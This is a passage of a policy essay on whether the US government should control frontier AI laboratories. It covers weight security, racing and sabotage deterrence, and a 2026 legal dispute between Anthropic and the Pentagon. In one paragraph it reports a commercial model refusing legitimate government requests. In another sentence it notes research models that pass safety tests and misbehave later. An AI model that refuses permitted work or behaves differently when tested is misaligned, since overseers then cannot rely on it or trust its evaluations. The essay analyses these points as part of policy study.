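Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of months could decide a war. Kannegieter (2024), one of the early critics of his timing, argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That objection is weaker now that many of the technical predictions have held up.

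It is less clear that a lead in AI would become a military one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that AI may improve in many small steps, none of them decisive. A country at step 30 might then dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. Armies also need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an opponent with superintelligence.

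Policy depends partly on how long a lead must be to decide a war, because the measured American lead in hacking is only four to seven months. If a lead that short can decide a war, almost any spending on protection is worthwhile. If it can't, a theft does damage, but the country can recover from it, and the government has less reason to take over. A model that can break into power companies is worth guarding even if it can't decide a war, but that is a better argument for good security than for a national project.

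### Whether rivals will try to take them

The public evidence of attempted theft is limited but fits what Aschenbrenner expected. Rodriguez, who interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reports that security staff at major laboratories tell him China has probably penetrated them already and could take what it really wanted. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the ratings that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

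In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody has shown publicly whether he was right. Chinese models came close to American ones, but distillation and good engineering could explain this without a break-in.

He also wrote that China had probably not yet recognised how important the technology was, and so had not tried its most extreme methods. A rival's effort depends on how valuable it thinks the target is. Even the most capable states save their top-priority operations for a few targets, and a laboratory that the US government had declared its most important defence project would surely be one of them. Public control could therefore provoke stronger attacks as well as improve the laboratory's defences.

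### Incentives: what a company loses and what a country loses

Aschenbrenner calls laboratory security a tragedy of the commons, because no laboratory wants to be the only one to accept a 10 percent slowdown for better security, although the country would be better off if they all did. Kokotajlo gives the same reason for the laboratories' weak defences.

Suppose, using invented figures, that protection costs $5 billion and cuts the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the company $10 billion and society, including the company, $100 billion.

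- The company's expected saving is 0.2 × $10 billion, or $2 billion, so it declines.
- Society's expected saving is 0.2 × $100 billion, or $20 billion, so someone should pay.

The company would pay for protection voluntarily only if a theft would cost it more than $25 billion ($5 billion divided by 0.2). Some companies would lose enough from a theft to justify paying for protection. Aschenbrenner notes that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, because their profits depend on secrecy. But a foreign intelligence service that steals a model may never compete for an AI company's customers, so the company could lose little from a theft that does great harm to the country.

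The government could correct the incentive in several ways:

| Policy | Result for the company | Result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 |
| The law requires protection | Loses $3 billion | Gain $18 billion |
| The law requires protection and the government pays $3 billion | 0 | Gain $15 billion |
| The government takes over and buys the same protection | No longer bears the cost | At best, the same total gain of $15 billion |

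A legal requirement or a subsidy gives society the whole $15 billion. A takeover gives no more than that unless the state also protects the model better, and it may slow the research or drive staff away. If state control cut the chance of theft by 30 percentage points instead of 20 for the same money, it would save another $10 billion. A takeover would then be worthwhile if the delays and departures cost less than $10 billion.

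Making the company liable for the full $100 billion would also correct its incentive in theory, but the victim may never notice the theft, and the company can't pay more than it owns. A requirement has a weakness too, because officials need auditors inside the company to check whether it has complied.

The example supports Aschenbrenner more strongly if several laboratories have equally good models, because a thief needs only one. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 50 percent chance of having their weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 75 percent. If one laboratory buys protection that cuts its own risk to 30 percent, the overall chance falls only to 65 percent. If both do, it falls to 51 percent, at a cost of $10 billion. A single merged laboratory with the same protection would have a 30 percent chance of theft and would pay for the protection only once.

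Merging laboratories would leave fewer sites to protect, an advantage that a rule for separate companies can't fully reproduce. But one site is easier to destroy than several, and a merger would end the competition that has driven much of the progress in AI. The advantage also disappears if a foreign or open-weight developer has nearly the same model, because the merger would not protect that developer's model.

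### Means: what only a state has

A government has several security tools that companies lack. Its intelligence agencies can watch foreign hacking units and warn of an attack before it starts. It can vet staff using secret records, threaten them with prison for leaking, and post soldiers around a building. It also controls some of what the highest security levels may require, such as NSA-certified encryption.

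Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that, even after a crash security programme at a private laboratory, China could probably steal the model weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought that only something like a government project could bring the risk below 10 percent. This is one person's judgement, and the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what it would take to stop such an operation.

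But the government can supply most of these tools without running the laboratory. It already shares intelligence with defence contractors and grants their employees security clearances. Laboratory staff are working on some of the other tools through the SL5 Task Force. The state must keep the powers of prosecution and armed force, but police and soldiers already protect plenty of private property.

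### Governments' own security record

Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is not perfect. It includes some of the worst thefts of secret information ever made public:

| Case | What the attackers obtained | How |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015 | Background-check records on about 22 million people, including fingerprints | Hackers linked to China used a contractor's login |
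| NSA hacking tools, published in 2016 and 2017 | Working attacks on widely used software | Never publicly established |
| CIA hacking tools, published in 2017 | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data, by the CIA's estimate | An employee, Joshua Schulte, copied them |
| SolarWinds, discovered in 2020 | Emails and other data from about nine federal agencies and 100 companies | Russian intelligence hid code in a supplier's software update |
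| A US Navy contractor, 2018 | 614 gigabytes, including plans for an anti-ship missile | Chinese hackers entered the contractor's unclassified network |

The thefts from the NSA and CIA are the most relevant to AI because hacking tools, like model weights, are digital files that many employees need to use and that are dangerous in the wrong hands. The two agencies had vetted staff, classified networks and laws against leaking, but they still lost the files. North Korean and Russian hackers then used one of the NSA's tools in attacks that disrupted hospitals, ports and factories around the world.

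The CIA's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that nobody was monitoring what users did on the system. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers added that if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead of publishing them, the CIA might still not have known. Google took about as long to catch Linwei Ding, so slow detection is a problem in both government and private companies.

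FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, discovered and reported the SolarWinds attack, which the government had not detected. At the Office of Personnel Management, an inspector general had reported weak security for years. The office faced no commercial competition, but its managers still put off fixing the problems. Public ownership changes who pays for security, but it doesn't guarantee that officials will spend the money.

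### What would count as a fair comparison

These cases don't prove that companies would do better. The government has far more secrets to protect and has faced hostile intelligence services for much longer. The public learns about its failures but not about the secrets it has kept. Three of the five thefts affected ordinary office systems or suppliers, which an isolated weight enclave is meant to avoid. The laboratories' apparently clean record on weights is also hard to interpret, because they may have missed or concealed thefts.

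A fair comparison would hold several things equal:

- The attacker. A state agency that stopped a top-priority operation has done better than a company that stopped a criminal gang.
- The asset and its users. A file that ten people can open is easier to protect than one that thousands need every day.
- The help available. The alternative to a state project is a company with government intelligence, vetting and money, and not the laboratories as they are now.
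- The cost. A site that loses nothing but does half as much research may not be an improvement.

The comparison with private development should also assume a realistic state project. The government has no separate pool of AI engineers, so it would hire or commandeer them from the same laboratories. It would also buy many of the same parts. Harris and Harris warn that a national project built from today's supply chains could put Chinese back doors into the country's most sensitive data centres.

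The best evidence would come from a trial in which the government built a small high-security site of its own and helped a company build another to the same standard. NSA teams would then attack both, as Nevo has proposed for important AI systems generally, and record how often they got in, how long it took anyone to notice, and how much each site slowed its researchers. No such comparison exists, so for now the claim that a state project would be more secure rests mainly on the state's legal powers, and the CIA case shows that these help little if managers neglect the basics.

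### From protecting a model to controlling it

If a trial showed that only government sites could protect the most dangerous models, officials would have a good reason to decide where the weights are kept and who can access them. That finding alone would not give them a reason to choose what the laboratory trains, who buys its products or who owns its shares. Nuclear power companies, for example, follow strict security rules, but those rules do not put the government in charge of selling electricity.

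In practice, it may be hard to stop security restrictions from growing into government control. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, points out that officials can raise a fair security objection at every stage. If a company sells access, someone may distil the model or find a jailbreak, and if it keeps the weights in its own data centre, someone may steal them. The company can answer only that an attack would be difficult or slow, which is unlikely to satisfy an intelligence official. Each new restriction deals with a real risk, but together they can put the government in charge without anyone having decided that it should be.

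Leicht thinks this process is already under way and can't be stopped, so he wants civilian agencies, Congress and independent evaluators to share the new powers. Sharing them would reduce the concentration of power that worries many opponents of a state project. It would also help security, because an outside evaluator has less reason than the agency in charge to hide a weakness.

Security can justify direct state control of a model if three conditions hold. A theft would have to do much more harm than the country could recover from. Companies would have to fail independent audits even with legal requirements and government help. And the state would have to do better in comparable tests. Current evidence partly supports the first condition for models that could automate AI research. The second is untested, because the government has not yet imposed such requirements or offered that help on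 the necessary scale, and there is no evidence for the third.

### Why a state project could fuel the race

The argument so far has treated the rival as a thief who acts the same whatever the United States does. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) instead consider how China would respond to an American project. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two beliefs behind the case for racing: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive.

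Good security would prevent theft from the project but increase the risk of war. If spies can get in, China will keep pace by stealing, as the Soviet Union did from Los Alamos. If they can't, China faces a permanent loss of its independence, including its ability to deter a nuclear attack. That would give it a reason to attack the project before it finishes, perhaps through hacking or a limited strike on data centres.

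Katzke and Futerman see three ways out and reject each one:

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then the United States has no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress. The size of the data centres and their power supply makes that unlikely.
- China might hold back because it thinks it can win. The race would then be so close that neither side could afford to pause for safety.

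This argument is strong against anyone who believes that a few months' lead will decide everything, because that belief gives the rival its reason to attack. It is weaker if AI improves gradually, as its authors acknowledge. It also applies whoever owns the laboratory, since if China feared an American superintelligence enough to bomb a government data centre, it would have the same reason to bomb a private one. But a state project with trillions of dollars and military guards would make the American government's intentions much harder to doubt.

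A preventive attack on a nuclear power also carries enormous risks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over an activity that looks harmless, and expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be more plausible if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that if rival countries can each wreck the other's AI project, neither may dare to start one. It calls this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who led Scale AI at the time. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI because they think rivals would see it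 and act to stop it. They present the balance as a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, and deny that they are recommending attacks.

A state that saw a rival close to a dangerous breakthrough could start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, both sides would avoid projects that might provoke sabotage or attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that this balance is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it, and that governments could improve both abilities.

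The critics doubt both conditions. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published their reply under the title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and others at RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have questioned the proposal's stability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think deterrence deserves further study, set out several problems:

- Cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states with skilled hackers.
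- Both governments have to believe in the threat. A leader who doesn't take superintelligence seriously will not be deterred.
- A government might mistake an ordinary data centre for a dangerous project and attack it.
- Better algorithms and chips will eventually let a developer work without large, visible sites, so the threat can only buy time.

Relying on mutual sabotage also conflicts with the case for public control, because a government can't do that while pursuing complete security. A project secure enough to stop spies would also stop most saboteurs, since both need access to the same machines. That would leave a rival with no option milder than a missile strike. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites are only a partial precedent for such an attack, since Iran was already at war and did not hit American soil.

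### When holding back is worthwhile

Game theory can make the disagreement about racing more precise. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that supporters of a race assume, then revise them twice. Higher numbers are better for the country concerned.

| What happens | Racing supporters' view | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner can dominate |
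|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs assumed by supporters of racing form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The first revision to these payoffs reflects dangers such as nuclear war and losing control of the AI. A race also leaves less time for safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. The second revision reflects doubt that a small lead would bring domination.

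The authors say that racing is then no longer the dominant choice. That is true in the strict sense, since racing alone is now only as good as mutual restraint. But racing is never worse in the final column, and it is better if the rival races, so these payoffs alone don't favour restraint. The case for restraint depends on the authors' further claim that a country's decision affects what its rival does.

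The same numbers show how large that effect must be. If *a* is the chance that the rival races when this country does, and *b* is the chance that it races when this country holds back, the expected results are:

racing: 3(1 − *a*) + 1*a* = 3 − 2*a*

holding back: 3(1 − *b*) + 0*b* = 3 − 3*b*

Holding back is better for the United States when the probability that China would race even if America held back (*b*) is less than two thirds of the probability that it would race against an American project (*a*). If *a* is 90 percent, for example, *b* must be below 60 percent. The threshold is only illustrative, because the authors warn against reading much into the exact payoffs.

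Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic because they use different payoffs. They give a country 10 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They call this a trust dilemma, because each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. Their conclusion follows mostly from treating even winning the race as close to a disaster. Someone who thinks winning would be safe and valuable will reject those payoffs, and the game can't settle that disagreement.

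### Theft and war in simulation games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and compete to develop very powerful AI.

Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Rival teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying it. This fits the prediction in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race leads to both spying and attack. But cooperation usually depended on governments stepping in, through public-private partnerships or nationalisation, so state control sometimes helped players slow down together.

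The findings come from the recollections of three people who ran the games, not a count of what happened in each one. The designers also wanted to teach players about catastrophic risks, and players face no real consequences for ordering a missile strike. The games are useful for showing which moves people find tempting, but not for estimating how likely a real government is to make them.

### If the rival races regardless

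Supporters of a national project can reply that American restraint will not stop China. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, but that holding back leaves a 20 percent chance that China builds it, with results just as bad for the United States. A government concerned only with national survival would then build it.

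Aschenbrenner adds that the United States could pause to deal with safety problems if it led by one or two years, but not if it led by one or two months. This is a good reason to prevent theft but a weaker reason to start a race now, since the measured lead is already much shorter than a year. Rendall and colleagues also point out that a lead helps safety only if the government is willing to give up some of it to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would.

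Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that China is racing at all. Its public statements and behaviour don't suggest an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies that benefit from it. Chinese laboratories also publish the weights of many of their best models, which would be odd in a secret national project. This is reasonable evidence about the companies but weaker evidence about any secret government work, and even if the Chinese government isn't racing today, it could start later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the hardest case, what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they argue that such certainty is unrealistic.

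A government can improve security before deciding whether China is racing. Protecting model weights preserves the American lead if China is racing, and it is still worthwhile if China is not, because criminals and other states may want the same models. Merging the laboratories and spending trillions on a larger cluster make sense only on a much more pessimistic view of China's intentions.

However, the two programmes could look alike from outside, since both involve guarded sites and researchers who stop publishing. A government that wants security without a race could reduce the confusion by declaring its largest sites and funding protection separately from training. Once the verification tools are ready, it could also let China check that nobody is using the protected sites for a sudden attempt at superintelligence.

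## Directing private laboratories without owning them

The US government has at least seven ways to influence a private AI laboratory without taking it over, and it used or threatened several of them in 2026. This section covers them roughly from mildest to strongest, although an equity stake can be mild or strong depending on the rights that come with the shares.

| Instrument | What it compels | Legal basis | What it does for security | How officials could abuse it |
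|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Nothing | An agreement with the developer | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Making refusal costly in other ways |
| Early access | Nothing, under the June 2026 order | Executive order and agreement | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Favouring one developer over another |
| Purchasing terms | Whatever a supplier must accept to win the contract | The government's freedom to choose suppliers | Makes supply more dependable | Demanding things unrelated to the purchase |
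| Clearances and security mandates | Vetting, secure sites, reports of break-ins | Contracts, regulations and statutes | Makes spying harder | Withholding clearances as punishment |
| Defense Production Act | Priority for government orders, answers to official surveys | The 1950 act | Secures supplies in an emergency | Forcing a company to change its product |
| Supply-chain designation | Removal of a supplier from government systems | Two procurement statutes | Keeps out sabotaged products | Punishing a critic |
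| Equity stake | Whatever the share terms allow | A negotiated deal and money from Congress | Little by itself | Pressing companies to hand over shares |

### Testing and early access

President Trump's order of June 2026 is the main American policy on early access. The White House had withdrawn a slightly different version in late May, which The Cairo Review takes as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

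The final order's 30 days of voluntary access before a wider release could be useful if officials report the flaws they find to the people who repair software. Open-weight models now match a new closed model's hacking ability after about four to seven months, so an extra month would give those people between a seventh and a quarter more time for repairs. But the NSA may prefer to keep some flaws for its own hackers.

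Classifying the hacking test that helps the NSA decide which models the order covers makes it harder for developers to evade the order. Nvidia has designed chips to fall just below a published performance limit, and a developer that knew the test questions could similarly design a model to score just below the threshold. But if the whole procedure is secret, a developer can't tell in advance whether its model is covered, or whether officials treat its competitors the same way. The administration had still not published the procedure in September.

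How voluntary the arrangement is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. OpenAI agreed in June to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved, while the export order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force. OpenAI may have agreed for good safety reasons, but it had just seen the Commerce Department impose that order on the models of a laboratory that disagreed with it.

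### Purchasing terms, clearances and security mandates

A government can set conditions on what it buys without any new law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts, so that suppliers could not add their own limits. Such terms make the supply of AI more dependable but do nothing to stop the theft of model weights. An agency could also require suppliers to protect their weights to a set standard. This may be the quickest way to improve security at a laboratory that wants the contract, but a laboratory that doesn't want it can refuse the terms.

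Companies that do classified work need a facility clearance, which involves checks on their owners, managers and buildings. Anthropic's took 18 months. The clearance covers the classified work, so it may not better protect the company's commercial models, which a spy might find just as useful. Defence contractors must also report many computer break-ins within 72 hours, but that rule mainly covers the government's information. Requiring every frontier laboratory to protect its own weights would probably take an act of Congress.

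Clearances also give officials power over individuals. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court left the decision to grant or refuse a clearance almost entirely to the executive branch. If a laboratory's chief scientist lost a clearance after criticising the government, a court would be reluctant to examine the reasons.

### The Defense Production Act and the steel mills

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders, so the Pentagon could get chips or electrical transformers ahead of other buyers. The government can also use the act to finance production or gather information from industry. President Biden used it to require developers to report their safety tests. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so officials have to check which powers are in force.

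It is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a developer change its model. The rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in February 2026, the company could have replied that its limits on use were regular terms. The Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model with two restrictions removed from the contract. That argument would be fairly strong for changing the contract, but weak for making Anthropic retrain a model that refused certain tasks. The act also excludes employment contracts, so engineers who objected to the work could resign.

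The best-known limit on this kind of power comes from the steel industry. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to prevent a strike by taking over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government instructions, so Truman was directing the companies more than nationalising them.

The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a similar power in 1947. The Defense Production Act then let the government requisition property, but the government had considered the procedure too slow. That power lapsed in 1953.

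Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such disputes. He distinguished three situations, which might apply to AI like this:

- Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its strongest. A priority order for a model that a laboratory already sells would probably qualify.
- Congress has said nothing, and the outcome is uncertain. An executive order that made early access compulsory, without relying on any statute, might belong here.
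- The action goes against what Congress has decided. The president's power is then at its weakest. Seizing a laboratory by decree could fall into this group, since Congress no longer provides the requisition power it once did.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon used a version called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial product. Staff could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and to help with offensive hacking, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Much of what is known about the dispute over those two limits comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

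In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Hegseth called these concerns understandable but said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Pentagon.

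A military operation made matters worse. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. News reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and said Anthropic had raised the matter with the software firm Palantir. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, wrote that the executive's questions raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

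On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

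Anthropic told the appeals court in Washington that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts, according to the case history in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. If the Pentagon had only ended its own agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million. The designation could cost Anthropic much more because it also affected what other companies could buy.

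### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. Congress sends challenges under one of them straight to the appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
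| Did Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate against protected speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | The Pentagon gave it one afterwards, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other opaque AI system. Its only remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

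Lin also struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The agency that buys for much of the civilian government had already restored Anthropic's products in April, after an earlier ruling by the same court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government acknowledged during the case that military contractors could still use Claude for commercial work.

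The appeals court in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, because the 2018 act defines a supply-chain risk more broadly. Both courts could therefore be right about the statutes, but their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The courts may have differed partly because Lin was also judging the ban on all federal use and the order to contractors, which went well beyond changing supplier and looked more like punishment.

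In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, saying it did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war. Truman also acted during a war and lost, but he had no statute to rely on. Because Hegseth had one, the Anthropic case depends largely on how broadly judges read it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would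 take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the government, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain while civilian agencies use it.

### Whether a developer's influence is a security risk

The majority's reasoning matters well beyond Anthropic. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean any skilful control, whatever the motive. Anthropic influences what Claude will refuse to do each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber", as Katsas put it. The Pentagon therefore depends on Anthropic's future choices, and a model with too many limits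 might stop working in the middle of an operation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called this prospect "deeply sobering".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate" showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, agrees in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that ordinary licence terms could now count as security threats. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

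Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths.

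However, the two limits the Pentagon objected to existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. Claude Gov's monitoring software could not change the model's behaviour or report to the company. Anthropic could still influence the next version through training, but the Pentagon could test that version before adopting it. Testing would not catch everything, since researchers have built models that pass safety tests and misbehave later, but that risk applies to any supplier's models.

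The main weakness of the majority's view as security policy is that every company that trains a model has the influence that worried Katsas, so excluding one leaves the Pentagon just as dependent on the others. Exclusion also gives suppliers a reason to keep quiet about what their models will refuse. The Pentagon would be better protected if it had a second supplier ready, tested each update, and had a contractual right to keep running the old version until the new one passed. Trump's June memorandum to the security agencies already moves toward this by forbidding suppliers to alter an essential system without the government's knowledge and approval.

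The government's behaviour also suggests that it did not consider Anthropic a saboteur. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model, and Lin noted in August that officials were still discussing working with the company on Mythos.

### Equity stakes and the October task force

In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in the public owning part of the leading laboratories. The American precedents show that a larger stake does not necessarily bring more control. In 2025 the government acquired about 10 percent of Intel without a seat on the board. That year it also received a single "golden share" in US Steel, which lets the president block plant closures and moving the headquarters, among other things. A similar share in a laboratory could let the government veto foreign investors or the transfer of model weights abroad.

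An ordinary stake in a laboratory would be expensive. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November. At that price, 10 percent would cost about $175 billion, nearly 20 times what the government put into Intel. Much of the Intel money came from grants that Congress had already approved for chip factories, and no comparable fund exists for AI laboratories.

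The government might instead ask for shares in return for permits, contracts or export licences. It already allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China only in return for a quarter of the revenue. A company that needs a licence can hardly refuse such terms. A government that profits when a laboratory grows also has less reason to delay a dangerous model. Public ownership could give citizens part of the profits from AI, but shares alone would not stop a spy from copying the model weights. If security is the aim, a golden share with a few published powers would be cheaper and easier to check.

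On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to the Washington Examiner. A task force could help agencies that now deal with laboratories separately, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. It can't compel a company to do anything unless a statute gives one of its members that power. Its influence on the laboratories is hard to judge from outside, and an intelligence chief's work is harder for the public to follow than a civilian agency's.

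### How China steers its laboratories

Chinese officials have more ways to influence a company and face fewer legal obstacles. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and file details with the country's internet regulator. Much of the assessment concerns politically forbidden answers. It gives the state some control over the models' output but does little to protect their weights from theft.

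The Chinese state also influences laboratories through its control of computing power. It builds large computing centres and pushes state-owned companies to invest in more. The current five-year plan provides for the government to buy computing services and to monitor and allocate computing power nationally, according to The Cairo Review. A laboratory that can't get enough chips elsewhere has a strong reason to cooperate with the officials who allocate them. American export controls have probably made Chinese laboratories more dependent on their government for computing power.

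The Chinese state also limits where AI companies' staff and money can go. In 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The state also has influence inside companies. A state-backed investor owns 1 percent of an important ByteDance subsidiary and appoints one of its directors, which gives it more say than the US government got with 10 percent of Intel.

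Beijing already has so much influence over private laboratories that it would gain little from seizing one. A seizure could drive engineers away, and a laboratory that answered mainly to officials might have less room to try risky ideas and could fall behind even with plenty of computing power. China's leaders seem to recognise this, since a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private companies and official plans emphasise better pay and freedom to change jobs.

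The Cairo Review expects Beijing to consider a takeover only in exceptional circumstances, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident, an American breakthrough or an indispensable laboratory that resists guidance. Even then, Beijing would probably start with stricter licences and direct instructions. The greater danger for China may be that officials add so many smaller controls that they slow the laboratories down.

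Each government can also misread the other. Chinese analysts see the Anthropic dispute, and reports that the company's engineers work inside the NSA, as proof that American laboratories serve the state. Some Americans assume that Chinese laboratories are effectively nationalised, although The Cairo Review finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's defence industry. Chinese military researchers do distil AI models, but they can do that without the laboratories' help.

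### Two readings of the trend

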